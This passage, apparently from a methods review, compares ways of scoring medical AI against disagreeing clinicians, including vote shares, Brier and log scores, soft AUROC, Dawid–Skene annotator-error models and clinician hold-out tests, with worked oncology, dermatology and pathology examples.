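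Models built for extended reasoning did not always do better. In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study that tested four models, GPT-4o scored 63.6% and the reasoning model o1-preview scored 58.5%, although o1-preview usually scores higher on medical benchmarks. The reasoning models chose the ends of the scale too often. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that about 30% of the questions contained irrelevant information, which the models treated as significant about 90% of the time.

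Reacting to irrelevant facts is a real fault, and a doctor who followed advice from a model that does this might order needless tests. But the scores also reflect how the models used the scale. In the three tests that Lubarsky and colleagues examined, the expert panels chose −2 or +2 for only 18% to 32% of their answers. A model that correctly judges a diagnosis more likely can lose most of the credit if it answers +2 where most of the panel answered +1. Gemini's 52.1% is close to what an examinee could earn on those three tests by always answering 0, although Gemini answered different questions.

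A three-point scale of "less likely", "no effect" and "more likely" would remove disagreements about degree. According to *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, some critics recommend this scale because the five-point scale can confuse even the expert panel. However, a three-point scale gives more credit for guessing. On the radiation oncology test, random answers would score 43.7% on it, compared with 35.8% on the five-point scale.

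*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) keeps the question format but drops the vote shares. Two emergency physicians rated 787 items from 194 real cases, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two gave exactly the same rating only 52.6% of the time. The benchmark scores AI models against the final ratings with weighted kappa. The models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored between 0.54 and 0.69.

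Mehandru and colleagues used three physicians because a full panel would have been too much work. Their method cannot distinguish between two answers that are both one step from the settled rating, even if half of all emergency physicians would give one and almost none would give the other. It also measures something different from the earlier percentages, so comparing the two sets of results does not show whether newer models have improved.

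Another way to save money is to replace the experts with language models. In *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners*, six language models served as the panel for a test that ChatGPT had written for 25 medical students. This may be useful for practice questions, but it would be circular for evaluating AI systems, because the score would measure how closely one language model resembles others.

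### Scoring probabilities

Some AI systems give a probability for each treatment instead of a single recommendation. Scoring them by the average probability they gave to the boards' choices rewards exaggeration. For the 49-year-old woman, a system that gives induction therapy 100% scores 0.64, while one that matches the boards' split between the two treatments scores only 0.54.

A proper scoring rule prevents this by giving the best expected score to a system that reports the probabilities it actually estimates. The Brier score is a well-known example. For each board, the evaluator subtracts 1 from the system's probability for the treatment the board chose, leaves the other probabilities unchanged, squares each result and adds the squares. The evaluator then averages these sums over the 11 boards. Lower scores are better.

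A system that gives induction therapy a probability of 1 scores (1 − 1)² + (0 − 0)² = 0 against each of the seven boards that chose it. Against each of the other four, it scores (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2. Its average score across the eleven boards is 8/11, or 0.73.

| Probability for induction therapy | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average probability given to a board's choice (higher is better) |
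|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 64% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0% | 1.27 | 0.36 |

If p is the system's probability for induction therapy and s is the share of boards that chose it, the average can be written as:

average Brier score = 2(p − s)² + 2s(1 − s)

The first part is zero only when p equals s, so 64% gives the lowest possible score. The second part, 0.46 here, comes from disagreement among the boards, and no system can reduce it.

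Some researchers report only the first part. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) uses the squared distance between the system's probabilities and the vote shares. This distance would be 0.26 for a system completely confident in induction therapy and 0 for one that matched the boards. Both versions rank systems in the same order on the same cases, but their figures are not comparable.

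The logarithmic score is another proper rule. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the system gave to the board's choice, so a system that gives 0% to a treatment a board chose receives an infinite penalty. This is useful if ruling out a reasonable treatment would be dangerous. But a single mistaken vote can then make a system's total penalty infinite, so evaluators may need to cap the penalty.

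Proper scoring fails if the evaluator first reduces the votes to a majority label. Suppose the boards split seven to four in favour of induction therapy for each of 100 patients, and a system gives that option a probability of 64% every time. The majority label is induction therapy for all 100, so the system appears underconfident by 36 percentage points, even though its probability matches the share of boards that favoured the therapy.

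Kohli observed this effect in a language task. For each of 3,113 pairs of sentences, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One version of an AI model learned from the majority labels and another from the share of votes each label received.

| Measure (lower is better) | Learned from majority labels | Learned from vote shares |
|---|---|---|
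| Calibration error against majority labels | 0.036 | 0.098 |
| Calibration error against vote shares | 0.090 | 0.031 |
| Squared distance from vote shares | 0.118 | 0.079 |

The version that learned from vote shares scored worse against majority labels and better against the full range of opinion. The two versions were about equally accurate, at 77% and 78%. Kohli also trained models to be less confident about every sentence pair. Greatly reducing confidence helped slightly on the most disputed pairs but more than doubled the error on the clearest ones. A system therefore has to recognise which cases are disputed rather than express doubt about all of them.

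The evaluator must also specify which probability the system should give. A system might estimate a 95% chance that induction therapy is best for the woman and also predict, correctly, that only 64% of boards would choose it. Vote shares can test only the prediction about the boards. If the instructions are unclear, a low score may only show that the system gave its estimate of what is best for her instead.

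### Soft AUROC and soft average precision

Many medical AI systems answer a yes-or-no question by giving each patient a score. Evaluators often summarise such a system's performance with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" patient. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Evaluators can also use average precision, which measures how well the system concentrates the "yes" patients at the top of the ranking.

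Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, give versions of both measures for soft labels. A patient for whom five of 11 boards chose surgery first counts as 5/11 of a "yes" and 6/11 of a "no". The calculation has four steps:

1. Sort the patients by the system's score, from highest to lowest.
2. Work down the list, keeping running totals of the "yes" shares and the "no" shares.
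3. At each patient, divide the running "yes" total by the final "yes" total to get the true positive rate, also called recall. Do the same with the "no" totals to get the false positive rate.
4. Divide the running "yes" total by the number of patients so far to get the precision.

Suppose a system ranks three of the Dutch patients by how suitable they are for surgery as the first treatment. Across the three patients, the "yes" shares add up to 15/11 and the "no" shares to 18/11.

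| Position | Boards choosing surgery first | True positive rate (recall) | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 11 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 5 of 11 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0 of 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Soft AUROC multiplies each true positive rate by the rise in the false positive rate at that patient and adds the results:

0.67 × 0.06 + 1.00 × 0.33 + 1.00 × 0.61 = 0.98

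Soft average precision multiplies each precision by the rise in recall:

0.91 × 0.67 + 0.68 × 0.33 + 0.45 × 0 = 0.83

A second system that swapped the last two patients would score 0.78 and 0.76. Under majority labels, only the first patient is a "yes". Both systems put that patient at the top, so both would have an ordinary AUROC and average precision of 1. The soft measures distinguish the two systems because five boards wanted surgery first for one of the swapped patients and none did for the other.

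Lionetti and colleagues also write soft AUROC as a sum over pairs of different patients. With fractional labels, the two formulas give different results because the one used above also compares each patient with themselves. Here the pairwise version gives 0.83 instead of 0.98. The gap is the same for every system scored on the same cases, so it doesn't affect their ranking, and it shrinks as the number of cases grows. Evaluators should still state which formula they used.

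Lionetti and colleagues tested four image-recognition networks on skin photographs and two collections of chest X-rays, VinDr and CheXpert. They report detailed results for 13 yes-or-no tasks. Switching to the soft measure changed which network ranked first in four of them for AUROC and in five for average precision.

| Task | Network | Ordinary AUROC | Soft AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin: colour | EfficientNet-b0 | 0.709 | 0.558 |
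| | VGG-16 | 0.694 | 0.560 |
| VinDr: collapsed lung | EfficientNet-b0 | 0.958 | 0.903 |
| | VGG-16 | 0.928 | 0.924 |
| CheXpert: enlarged heart | EfficientNet-b0 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| | VGG-16 | 0.717 | 0.694 |

For each task, Lionetti and colleagues calculated R-squared, which is 1 when the soft scores plotted against the ordinary ones fall exactly on a line. The lowest value was 0.465, for the AUROC of collapsed lung. They attribute this value to CheXpert in the text but to VinDr in the table. Recalculating from the four networks' scores gives about 0.46 for VinDr and 0.92 for CheXpert, so the table is correct.

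Many of the changes in rank are small. The skin colour result depends on a difference of 0.002, and four networks are too few to estimate R-squared precisely. The skin labels came from groups of students who rated each feature on a scale, so a soft label of 0.5 might mean that the students disagreed or that they all gave a middling rating. The X-ray results are better evidence about expert disagreement, although VinDr had only three readings per image.

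Models from a public X-ray competition also ranked differently under the soft measures. For enlarged hearts, the model with the highest ordinary AUROC ranked sixth on soft AUROC, but the top six soft scores were within 0.004 of one another. In a separate test on nine tasks, Lionetti and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the annotations and ranked the networks each time. Soft average precision gave significantly more stable rankings than ordinary average precision in eight tasks, and soft AUROC gave significantly more stable rankings than ordinary AUROC in three. The soft measures are therefore worth reporting alongside the ordinary ones, but when scores are nearly equal, a change in which model ranks first is weak evidence that one system is better.

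Neither measure extends directly to a guideline tree. An evaluator could turn 48 treatments into 48 yes-or-no questions, but many treatments would have few or no votes, and the calculation would ignore the path that led to each one. Both measures also depend only on how a system ranks patients, so they can't show whether it chose the right treatment for one woman or whether its 64% estimate was accurate.

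### Whether popular answers are good answers

The main objection to vote shares is that specialists can share a habit or a mistake. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for evaluating medical AI against real treatment outcomes, describes agreement with clinicians as conformity that may have little to do with the truth. In one example, the counts from comparing GPT-4.1's answers with clinicians' answers would fit if GPT-4.1 were always right and the clinicians were right 78.5% of the time, but also if the clinicians were right 87.6% of the time and GPT-4.1 66.2%.

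Habit affects expert votes in cancer care. In the pancreatic cancer survey described earlier, Dutch oncologists were more willing than others to delay chemotherapy. A Dutch panel would therefore give more credit for waiting than a panel from elsewhere would for the same written cases. Doctors may also answer a test differently from how they practise. *Position* cites a 2022 study that found physicians may follow guidelines less closely when treating their own relatives.

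Supporters of soft labels reply that persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) makes this argument mainly from language tasks like Kohli's, where the range of readers' interpretations is part of what a sentence means. The argument is weaker for oncology, because a patient's chance of surviving does not depend on how many boards favour her treatment.

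The objection also applies to the alternatives, because majority labels and acceptable sets come from clinicians too. But vote shares also turn popularity into a degree of correctness. Chemoradiotherapy earns 4/7 of a point for the Dutch patient because four boards chose it, although no one judged it to be 4/7 as good as induction therapy. If a trial later showed that chemoradiotherapy was better, a system that had recommended it would still have the lower score.

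Patient outcomes would be a more direct test, but the evidence is often missing. Hoeijmakers and colleagues chose stage 3A partly because there was no clear evidence about which strategy worked best. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), which concerns predictions of neurological recovery, offers a partial solution. Where a patient's outcome is known, the researchers score the AI system against it. Where it is uncertain, they compare the system's probability with the experts' pooled estimate. They report the two results separately, which keeps expert opinion from being mistaken for fact. This approach works less well for treatment choice, because even a known outcome doesn't show how the patient would have done on a different treatment.

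Vote shares are therefore sound evidence of how well a system reflects current specialist opinion. That is useful if the system is meant to warn a doctor that colleagues would be divided, or to prepare a board for a likely dispute. They are much weaker evidence that following the system would help patients.

### When an acceptable set is safer

An acceptable set is better when the evaluator wants to know whether a recommendation is reasonable. If the guideline supports both induction therapy and chemoradiotherapy for the woman, a system should not lose almost half a point for choosing the less common one.

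Scoring against an acceptable set of answers is also safer when some of the votes may be mistakes. Suppose ten of 11 oncologists recommend a targeted drug for a patient with an EGFR mutation, and one overlooks the mutation and recommends immunotherapy. Script-concordance scoring gives the immunotherapy answer 1/10 of a point, and a proper scoring rule rewards a system for giving it a 9% probability. Experts who check an acceptable set can exclude that answer.

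Some questions have only one correct answer, even if many clinicians get it wrong. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) gives the example of whether a clinical note preserved an emergency instruction. If clinicians disagree about that, someone should check the note. In a guideline path, a tumour's recorded size or a laboratory result also has one correct answer, but operability may warrant a soft label.

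With only two or three readings per case, vote shares are too rough to score fine differences between systems. A set of acceptable answers needs fewer opinions if the experts review the rival answers directly, but it gives the same credit to an answer that ten boards chose as to one that a single board chose. Evaluators can keep both kinds of information by first checking whether the recommendation is in the set and then separately reporting how many experts chose it.

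## Estimating annotator error with statistical models

Vote shares, and soft measures such as those of Lionetti and colleagues, are unreliable when they are based on few votes, and most benchmarks collect only one or two per case. Suppose an evaluator starts by treating every possible split between two drugs as equally likely. After one vote for nivolumab, the share of all oncologists who prefer it could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 99%. After a second vote for nivolumab, the range is still 29% to 99%.

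A statistical model can learn more from the same votes by pooling evidence across patients. If an annotator often disagrees with colleagues about other patients, that is a reason to doubt the annotator's label for this patient.

### The Dawid–Skene model

The best-known model comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which addressed errors in patient records. The model estimates each annotator's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table of the probabilities of each answer for each true label. For example, an oncologist might choose radiation for 5% of the patients who should have surgery, and surgery for 20% of those who should have radiation.

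The calculation has four steps:

1. Guess the true label for each case, usually by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with the guessed labels to estimate the error rates, and count how common each label is.
3. Use these estimates to calculate the probability of each label for each case. More accurate annotators get more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

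This is an expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure".

Suppose oncologists A, B and C each choose surgery or radiation for the same 100 patients. For simplicity, assume that each treatment is right for half the patients and that each oncologist wrongly chooses surgery as often as radiation.

| Answers | Patients | Final probability that the majority label is right |
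|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 51 | 99% |
| A alone differs | 11 | 51% |
| B alone differs | 15 | 84% |
| C alone differs | 23 | 94% |

The first guess is the majority label, which A matches for 89 patients, B for 85 and C for 77. A alone differs from the majority for 11 patients. For each of them, the majority is right if A is wrong and B and C are right, which has a probability of 0.11 × 0.85 × 0.77 = 0.072. A is right if B and C are both wrong, which has a probability of 0.89 × 0.15 × 0.23 = 0.031. The majority label is therefore right with a probability of 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.031), or 70%. In the next round, each of these 11 patients counts as 30% of a correct answer for A.

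| Estimated accuracy | First guess | After one update | After two updates | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89.0% | 87.8% | 87.9% | 90.0% |
| B | 85.0% | 82.4% | 81.7% | 80.0% |
| C | 77.0% | 72.4% | 71.0% | 70.0% |

The majority's labels are still the most probable, but the evaluator now knows which ones are uncertain. When A disagrees with both colleagues, A's label is almost as probable as theirs, so a fourth reading would be most useful for those 11 patients.

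The same counts would fit equally well if A were right 10% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, because reversing every true label leaves all the agreements unchanged. Here, starting from the majority vote leads EM to the sensible solution. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that with more complicated data, it is hard to know how good EM's solution is.

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) applied this kind of model to three radiologists' readings of chest X-rays from 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. The radiologists were looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs.

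| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases, treating the majority vote as true | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| Missed cases, estimated by the model | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| False alarms, estimated by the model | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

The majority vote made all three readers look better, because it counted thickening that two of them missed as absent. But the model's estimates are imprecise, because only about 91 of the men had thickening. The 95% interval for the share of cases that reader 1 missed runs from about 2% to 45%.

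### Why two readers cannot show who is wrong

If C had not taken part in the surgery example, the evaluator would know only that A and B disagreed about 26 of 100 patients. A could be right 90% of the time and B 80%, or the reverse. Each could be right about 85% of the time, or A could be perfect and B right 74% of the time. Assessing 1,000 patients would give a more precise disagreement rate, but the evaluator still could not tell which explanation is true.

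Walter and Irwig explain why the model needs at least three readers. Two readers answering a yes-or-no question can produce four combinations of answers. Once the number of patients is fixed, these give three independent counts, but the model has five unknowns: two error rates for each reader and the share of patients whose true answer is "yes". Three readers give seven counts for seven unknowns. Four readers give 15 counts for nine unknowns, and the extra counts let the evaluator check whether the model fits. Walter and Irwig suggest using three to five readers.

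The three readers need not all see the same patients, provided that each pair shares enough of them. In the example, A and B agree on 74% of patients, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Under the example's simplifying assumptions, those three rates are enough to find A's accuracy, a:

2a − 1 = √((2 × 0.74 − 1) × (2 × 0.66 − 1) / (2 × 0.62 − 1)) = 0.8

This gives a = 0.90, as before. A builder who can get only two readings per case should therefore rotate the pairs, but the method still needs many cases. With 40 shared patients per pair, the margin of error on A's accuracy would be more than 30 percentage points, and with 1,000 it would be about seven.

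CancerGUIDE has far too few double readings to estimate annotator error with a statistical model. With 48 treatments, one annotator's full confusion matrix contains 48 × 47 = 2,256 error rates, so 13 annotators have more than 29,000. The benchmark has 132 readings, and the 110 cases with a single reading provide no direct evidence about which annotators are accurate.

Evaluators with too few readers can compensate by using outside information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the Dawid–Skene model with only two annotators, both AI classifiers that sorted comments in computer code. The researchers started the calculation from 400 trusted human labels and assumed that each classifier would give the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. A builder of oncology AI could do the same with a panel's labels, but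 the estimated error rates would depend on the panel being right.

### Carrying the uncertainty into the score

EM produces a single best estimate of each error rate. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, point out that this estimate is often exactly 0 or 1, which is rarely plausible. An oncologist with no apparent mistakes in five cases would get an error rate of zero, and the model would treat their next answer as certain to be correct.

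A Bayesian version starts with a prior, a mild assumption about the error rates that the data can change. The default prior in Pullin and colleagues' software counts about as much as eight imaginary cases, 60% of them answered correctly. If the evaluator knew the true labels, an annotator who answered five out of five cases correctly would have an estimated accuracy of (5 + 4.8) / (5 + 8), or 75%, instead of 100%. This default suits questions with fewer than about ten possible answers. It is too optimistic for much longer lists, so a builder with 48 treatments to choose from might need to change it.

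The Bayesian model gives a probability for every possible label and a range for every error rate. To carry this uncertainty into a score, the evaluator draws a complete set of labels at random from the model, scores the AI system against them, and repeats this many times. The average score is the estimated accuracy, and the spread of scores shows how much the result depends on uncertain labels.

Two hypothetical AI systems answer the surgery question for the same 100 patients. One system's answers always match the majority's, and the other's always match A's.

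| AI system | Score against majority labels | Average score over possible labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always matches the majority | 100% | 90% |
| Always matches A | 89% | 90% |

Majority labels make the first system look far better, although the two systems are about equally likely to be right. Depending on which possible labels are correct, most of the first system's scores would fall between 85% and 95%, even with the oncologists' error rates fixed at their final estimates. Allowing for uncertainty in those rates would widen the range.

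A label probability of 51% means that the model cannot tell which of two treatments is right, not that the experts are evenly divided.

### Skin conditions and ranked diagnoses

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on AI systems that identify skin conditions from photographs. For each case, dermatologists selected every condition they thought possible from a list of 419 and rated their confidence in each. One dermatologist's ratings were not comparable with another's, so the researchers kept only the order in which each dermatologist ranked the conditions, including ties.

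For one patient, six dermatologists gave these answers:

| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical mole | |
| 3 | Haemangioma | Mole, melanoma or bruising | |
| 4 | Haemangioma, melanoma or skin tag | | |
| 5 | Melanoma | | |
| 6 | Haemangioma | Melanoma | Mole |

Earlier evaluations with these data gave 1 point to a first choice, 1/2 to a second and 1/3 to a third, and split points equally between tied choices. Here, haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, gets 2.83 points, and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, gets 2.33. Haemangioma becomes the only label, so the score doesn't reflect that melanoma was a close second.

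Stutz and colleagues replaced the single label with two statistical models. The first treats the points as votes and uses a Dirichlet distribution to draw many possible sets of shares around them. The second, Plackett–Luce, gives each condition a weight and treats a dermatologist's ranking as a series of draws without replacement. If haemangioma had a weight of 0.5 and melanoma 0.3, the chance of ranking them first and second would be 0.5 × 0.3 / (1 − 0.5) = 0.30. The calculation starts from the rankings and infers the weights that could have produced them.

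The researchers drew 1,000 sets of weights from each model. In each draw, an AI system counted as correct if its three suggestions included the condition with the highest weight. For the patient above, two systems compared as follows.

| AI system's three suggestions | Against the single label | Plackett–Luce | Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical mole, haemangioma, mole | 1 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Haemangioma, mole, melanoma | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

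Scoring against a single label misses the first system's failure to mention melanoma. The top condition was considerably uncertain in at least a quarter of the test cases. Accuracy differed by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, and scoring against fixed labels usually gave higher accuracy than averaging over the draws. When the researchers required a system to match all of the dermatologists' top two or three conditions, accuracy fell sharply and the ranking of the four systems changed.

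The size of these effects depends partly on an assumed reliability setting in both models, which works roughly like counting each dermatologist's answer several times. A higher setting makes the labels more certain and usually raises the AI systems' scores. The data do not show which setting is right, so Stutz and colleagues reported results for a range of settings. The four-point spread comes from a medium setting. Unlike Dawid and Skene, they did not estimate separate error rates for each doctor.

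The researchers also informally discussed the most uncertain cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive photographs and little to mistakes. In such cases, the models help mainly by keeping a second plausible diagnosis in the score.

### Predicting agreement with the next pathologist

An evaluator can also estimate how often an AI system would agree with another qualified reader, without inferring the true label. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (Olayinka, 2026) does this for one program that detects cell nuclei in breast cancer images. Five readers had examined 1,144 selected locations on slides from five patients, first without help and later with suggestions from a different algorithm.

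Average agreement between the program and the readers was 54.7% in both conditions. But when the same reader judged the same location in both, the answer changed 19.6% of the time. The changes almost cancelled out, because 515 brought the reader into agreement with the program and 503 did the opposite. An evaluator who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that the labels were stable.

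The study cannot show how much of the switching was due to the suggestions. The unaided readings always came first, so the readers had more experience by the second round, and some would have changed their answers anyway.

Olayinka's models predicted agreement with a future reader by estimating how much the five readers differed and then simulating new readers who differed by similar amounts. The estimated difference between the two conditions stayed close to zero under most assumptions, but the level of agreement changed.

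| Assumption | Agreement without suggestions | Agreement with suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Program and readers modelled separately | 53% | 53% |
| Program and readers find the same locations hard | 58% | 58% |
| Full range over the main alternatives tested | 42% to 65% | 41% to 64% |

The alternatives included leaving out one patient at a time and assuming various links between the program's mistakes and the readers'. Five readers and five patients are too few to show which assumption is best.

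Even raw agreement needs to be compared with a simple baseline. Without suggestions, the readers reported a nucleus in about 84% of their judgements, so a program that always reported one would have matched them far more often than the real program did. Agreement with a future reader is a clear target, but it still depends on which cases the evaluator selects.

### Modelling a guideline one branch at a time

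Statistical models of annotator error could be more practical when annotators follow a guideline path, because the path breaks a treatment choice into smaller questions. Disagreement compounds along a path, so if annotators agreed 93% of the time on each of six independent decisions, they would agree on the whole path about 65% of the time (0.93⁶), close to CancerGUIDE's 0.636.

A benchmark builder could estimate annotators' error rates for each decision in a care pathway instead of for each final treatment. This is a proposal, and the figures are only illustrative. A yes-or-no decision needs two error rates per annotator, compared with 2,256 for a list of 48 treatments. Two readings of 121 patients would give about 610 comparisons across six decisions, instead of 121 comparisons of the final treatment. Patients who receive different treatments can also go through the same earlier decisions,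 so all of them would help show whether annotators disagree about staging, operability or biomarkers.

The amount of evidence falls quickly further down the tree, for example when every node splits the patients evenly between two branches and the builder can compare two annotators only while they remain on the same path.

| Decision | Comparisons available at each node |
|---|---|
| First | 121 |
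| Second | 56 |
| Third | 26 |
| Fourth | 12 |
| Fifth | 6 |
| Sixth | 3 |

Partial pooling could help with the sparse nodes. Pullin and colleagues describe a version of the Dawid–Skene model that pulls each annotator's error rates towards the group's average unless there is strong evidence that they differ from it. A builder could do the same with the estimate for a rarely visited node, pulling it towards the average for similar nodes, such as other decisions about operability. This would work badly if the rare node were unusually difficult.

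The patients who reach later nodes in both annotators' paths are also unrepresentative. Suppose 70 of 100 patients are clear cases, on which annotators agree 97% of the time at every node, and 30 are borderline, on which they agree 60% of the time. Agreement at the first node is 86%. Many borderline patients then drop out of the comparison because the annotators have taken different branches. Agreement among the remaining patients is 89% at the second node, which makes the second decision look easier than the first even though both are equally hard.

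To correct for this, the builder could give both annotators the same earlier decisions for a sample of patients and ask only about the next decision. For example, both could assume that the invented lung cancer patient can safely have surgery and then choose her drugs. This would measure disagreement about drugs even if the annotators had disagreed about surgery, but it would require extra readings.

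### When the assumptions fail

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each case has a single correct label. If nivolumab and pembrolizumab are both acceptable, the model can record an oncologist's consistent preference for the less popular drug as a high error rate. Walter and Irwig warn that readers who often depart from the majority may be using different criteria rather than making more mistakes. In *Learn2Agree*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021) argue that some clinical tasks, such as judging whether a patient's movements show signs of pain, have no underlying truth to estimate. They train AI systems to agree with the annotators instead. For treatment choices, a builder could first group all acceptable answers and use the model only to find answers outside the group.

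**Independent errors.** The model also assumes that, for a given true label, one annotator's mistake makes another's no more likely. Suppose A and B trained together and always give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time, while C works independently and is right 90% of the time. Under the simplifying assumptions of the surgery example, the model would rate A and B as perfect and C as only 74% accurate. C would get the lowest rating despite being the most accurate, because the model treats A and B's shared answer as two independent votes.

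With exactly three readers, there are no spare counts to check whether the readers share errors. Walter and Irwig noted that shared errors could explain why readers 1 and 3 had similar results in the asbestos study. Olayinka's simulations show that shared errors also affect comparisons with AI. When the link between the program's and the readers' answers differed between the two conditions, the models' 95% intervals for the change in agreement missed the true value in every run. A builder can reduce the risk by choosing annotators from different hospitals, though people who trained on the same guideline may still overlook the same things.

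*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the Dawid–Skene model also assumes that each annotator behaves the same way throughout. An annotator who tires or learns a new rule halfway through has no single error rate. The one-in-five changes among Olayinka's readers show how much answers can vary between rounds. The builder can record when and under what conditions each annotator read each case, and compare early readings with later ones.

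The model accepts repeated readings by the same person but treats them as independent evidence, so an oncologist's mistake would count three times if she gave the same wrong answer three times. *BayesPath* (2026) adapts the model to estimate an AI system's own misreadings of tissue slides. It uses the share of votes for each answer, so all the votes on one slide together count as one vote. Without using the true labels, the adapted model still found the system's main confusions, such as mistaking heart tissue for other muscle. A builder could weight an oncologist's repeat readings in the same way, so that repeating a mistake would not give it extra weight.

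## Comparing AI with other clinicians or with its own repeated answers

The Dawid–Skene model estimates which label is right. An evaluator can avoid that step by testing whether an AI system disagrees with clinicians more than they disagree with one another. If few clinicians are available, the evaluator can also give the system the same case several times and check whether its answer changes. Both methods reduce dependence on any single label, but neither directly shows that an answer is good for the patient.

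### Holding out one clinician at a time

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a procedure for deciding whether an AI system can replace a human annotator. The procedure needs at least three annotators and, by the paper's estimate, 50 to 100 cases.

1. Set one clinician aside.
2. For each case, count how many of the remaining clinicians gave the same answer as that clinician, and how many gave the same answer as the AI system. Whichever has more matches is closer to the group.
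3. Take the share of cases in which the clinician was closer and subtract the share in which the system was closer.
4. Test whether this gap is significantly smaller than a margin chosen in advance. If it is, the system wins against that clinician.
5. Repeat for every clinician, correcting for the number of tests. The system passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The result can depend heavily on the margin. In the surgery example, oncologists A, B and C were right for 90%, 80% and 70% of patients. Suppose an AI system is right for 70%, and everyone's mistakes are independent. For 100 patients, the expected results are as follows.

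| Clinician held out | Clinician closer to the other two | AI system closer | Tied | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 6 | 78 | 0.10 |
| B | 16 | 10 | 74 | 0.06 |
| C | 16 | 16 | 68 | 0 |

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 0.2 when the annotators are experts and 0.1 when they are untrained online workers. This system wins against all three oncologists with a margin of 0.2, although it is less accurate than two of them, and against none with a margin of 0.1. The margin represents the money and effort the AI system saves, but for treatment decisions it should also depend on how much harm the extra errors could do.

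The procedure is a non-inferiority test, so a system fails only if it might be worse than the clinicians by more than the margin. An equivalence test applies the margin in both directions, so a system also fails if it agrees with clinicians much more than they agree with one another. This matters if the system is supposed to reproduce their range of opinion.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for cases that different people have read. The method draws three human answers for each case, replaces one with the AI system's answer and compares agreement in the mixed panel with agreement in the human one. By default, disagreement may rise by a tenth. If human agreement is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so agreement in the mixed panel may fall to 0.56. The method repeats this comparison on many random resamples of the cases, and the system passes if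 it stays within the limit in at least 95% of them.

Omar and colleagues checked the method on photographs of everyday objects with known correct answers. Human annotators were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine AI set-ups that were at least as accurate as the annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. However, clinicians disagree about treatment far more than people disagree about everyday objects. Because the margin grows with human disagreement, even random answers began to pass in simulations when human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the method only when agreement is at least 0.2. The Dutch tumour boards would barely qualify, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.22 on treatment.

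Three readings of 100 cases would cost about $116,000 at CancerGUIDE's rates. Only 11 cases in that benchmark have at least two readings, so neither test can use its existing labels.

### RPAD and RRAD

*How to Evaluate Medical AI* (Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same comparison as a ratio, using the relative precision and relative recall of algorithmic diagnostics (RPAD and RRAD). Each clinician and the AI system list k possible diagnoses for every case. Precision is the share of the k × k pairings between two lists in which the diagnoses match. Recall is the share of cases with at least one match. If two lists of three diagnoses have two matching pairings, the precision for that case is 2/9, and the case counts as a match for recall.

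RPAD divides the system's agreement with clinicians by the clinicians' agreement with one another:

RPAD = ((1 − H) × best AI–clinician precision + H × average AI–clinician precision) / ((1 − H) × worst clinician–clinician precision + H × average clinician–clinician precision)

RRAD uses the same formula, with recall in place of precision. H is a "hardness" setting from 0 to 1. When H is 1, the formula compares the two averages, and a result above 1 means that the system agrees with clinicians more than they agree with one another. When H is 0, it compares the system's best match with the worst match between any two clinicians.

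In the surgery example, the pairs of oncologists agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of patients. The AI system that is right for 70% of patients would agree with A, B and C on 66%, 62% and 58%. RPAD is 0.62 / 0.673 = 0.92 at the hardest setting and 0.66 / 0.62 = 1.06 at the easiest. Kopanichuk and colleagues take a result above 1 at the easiest setting to mean that a system deserves a place among the experts. This is an easy standard to meet, because the system only has to agree with one clinician more often than the most discordant pair of clinicians agree with each other.

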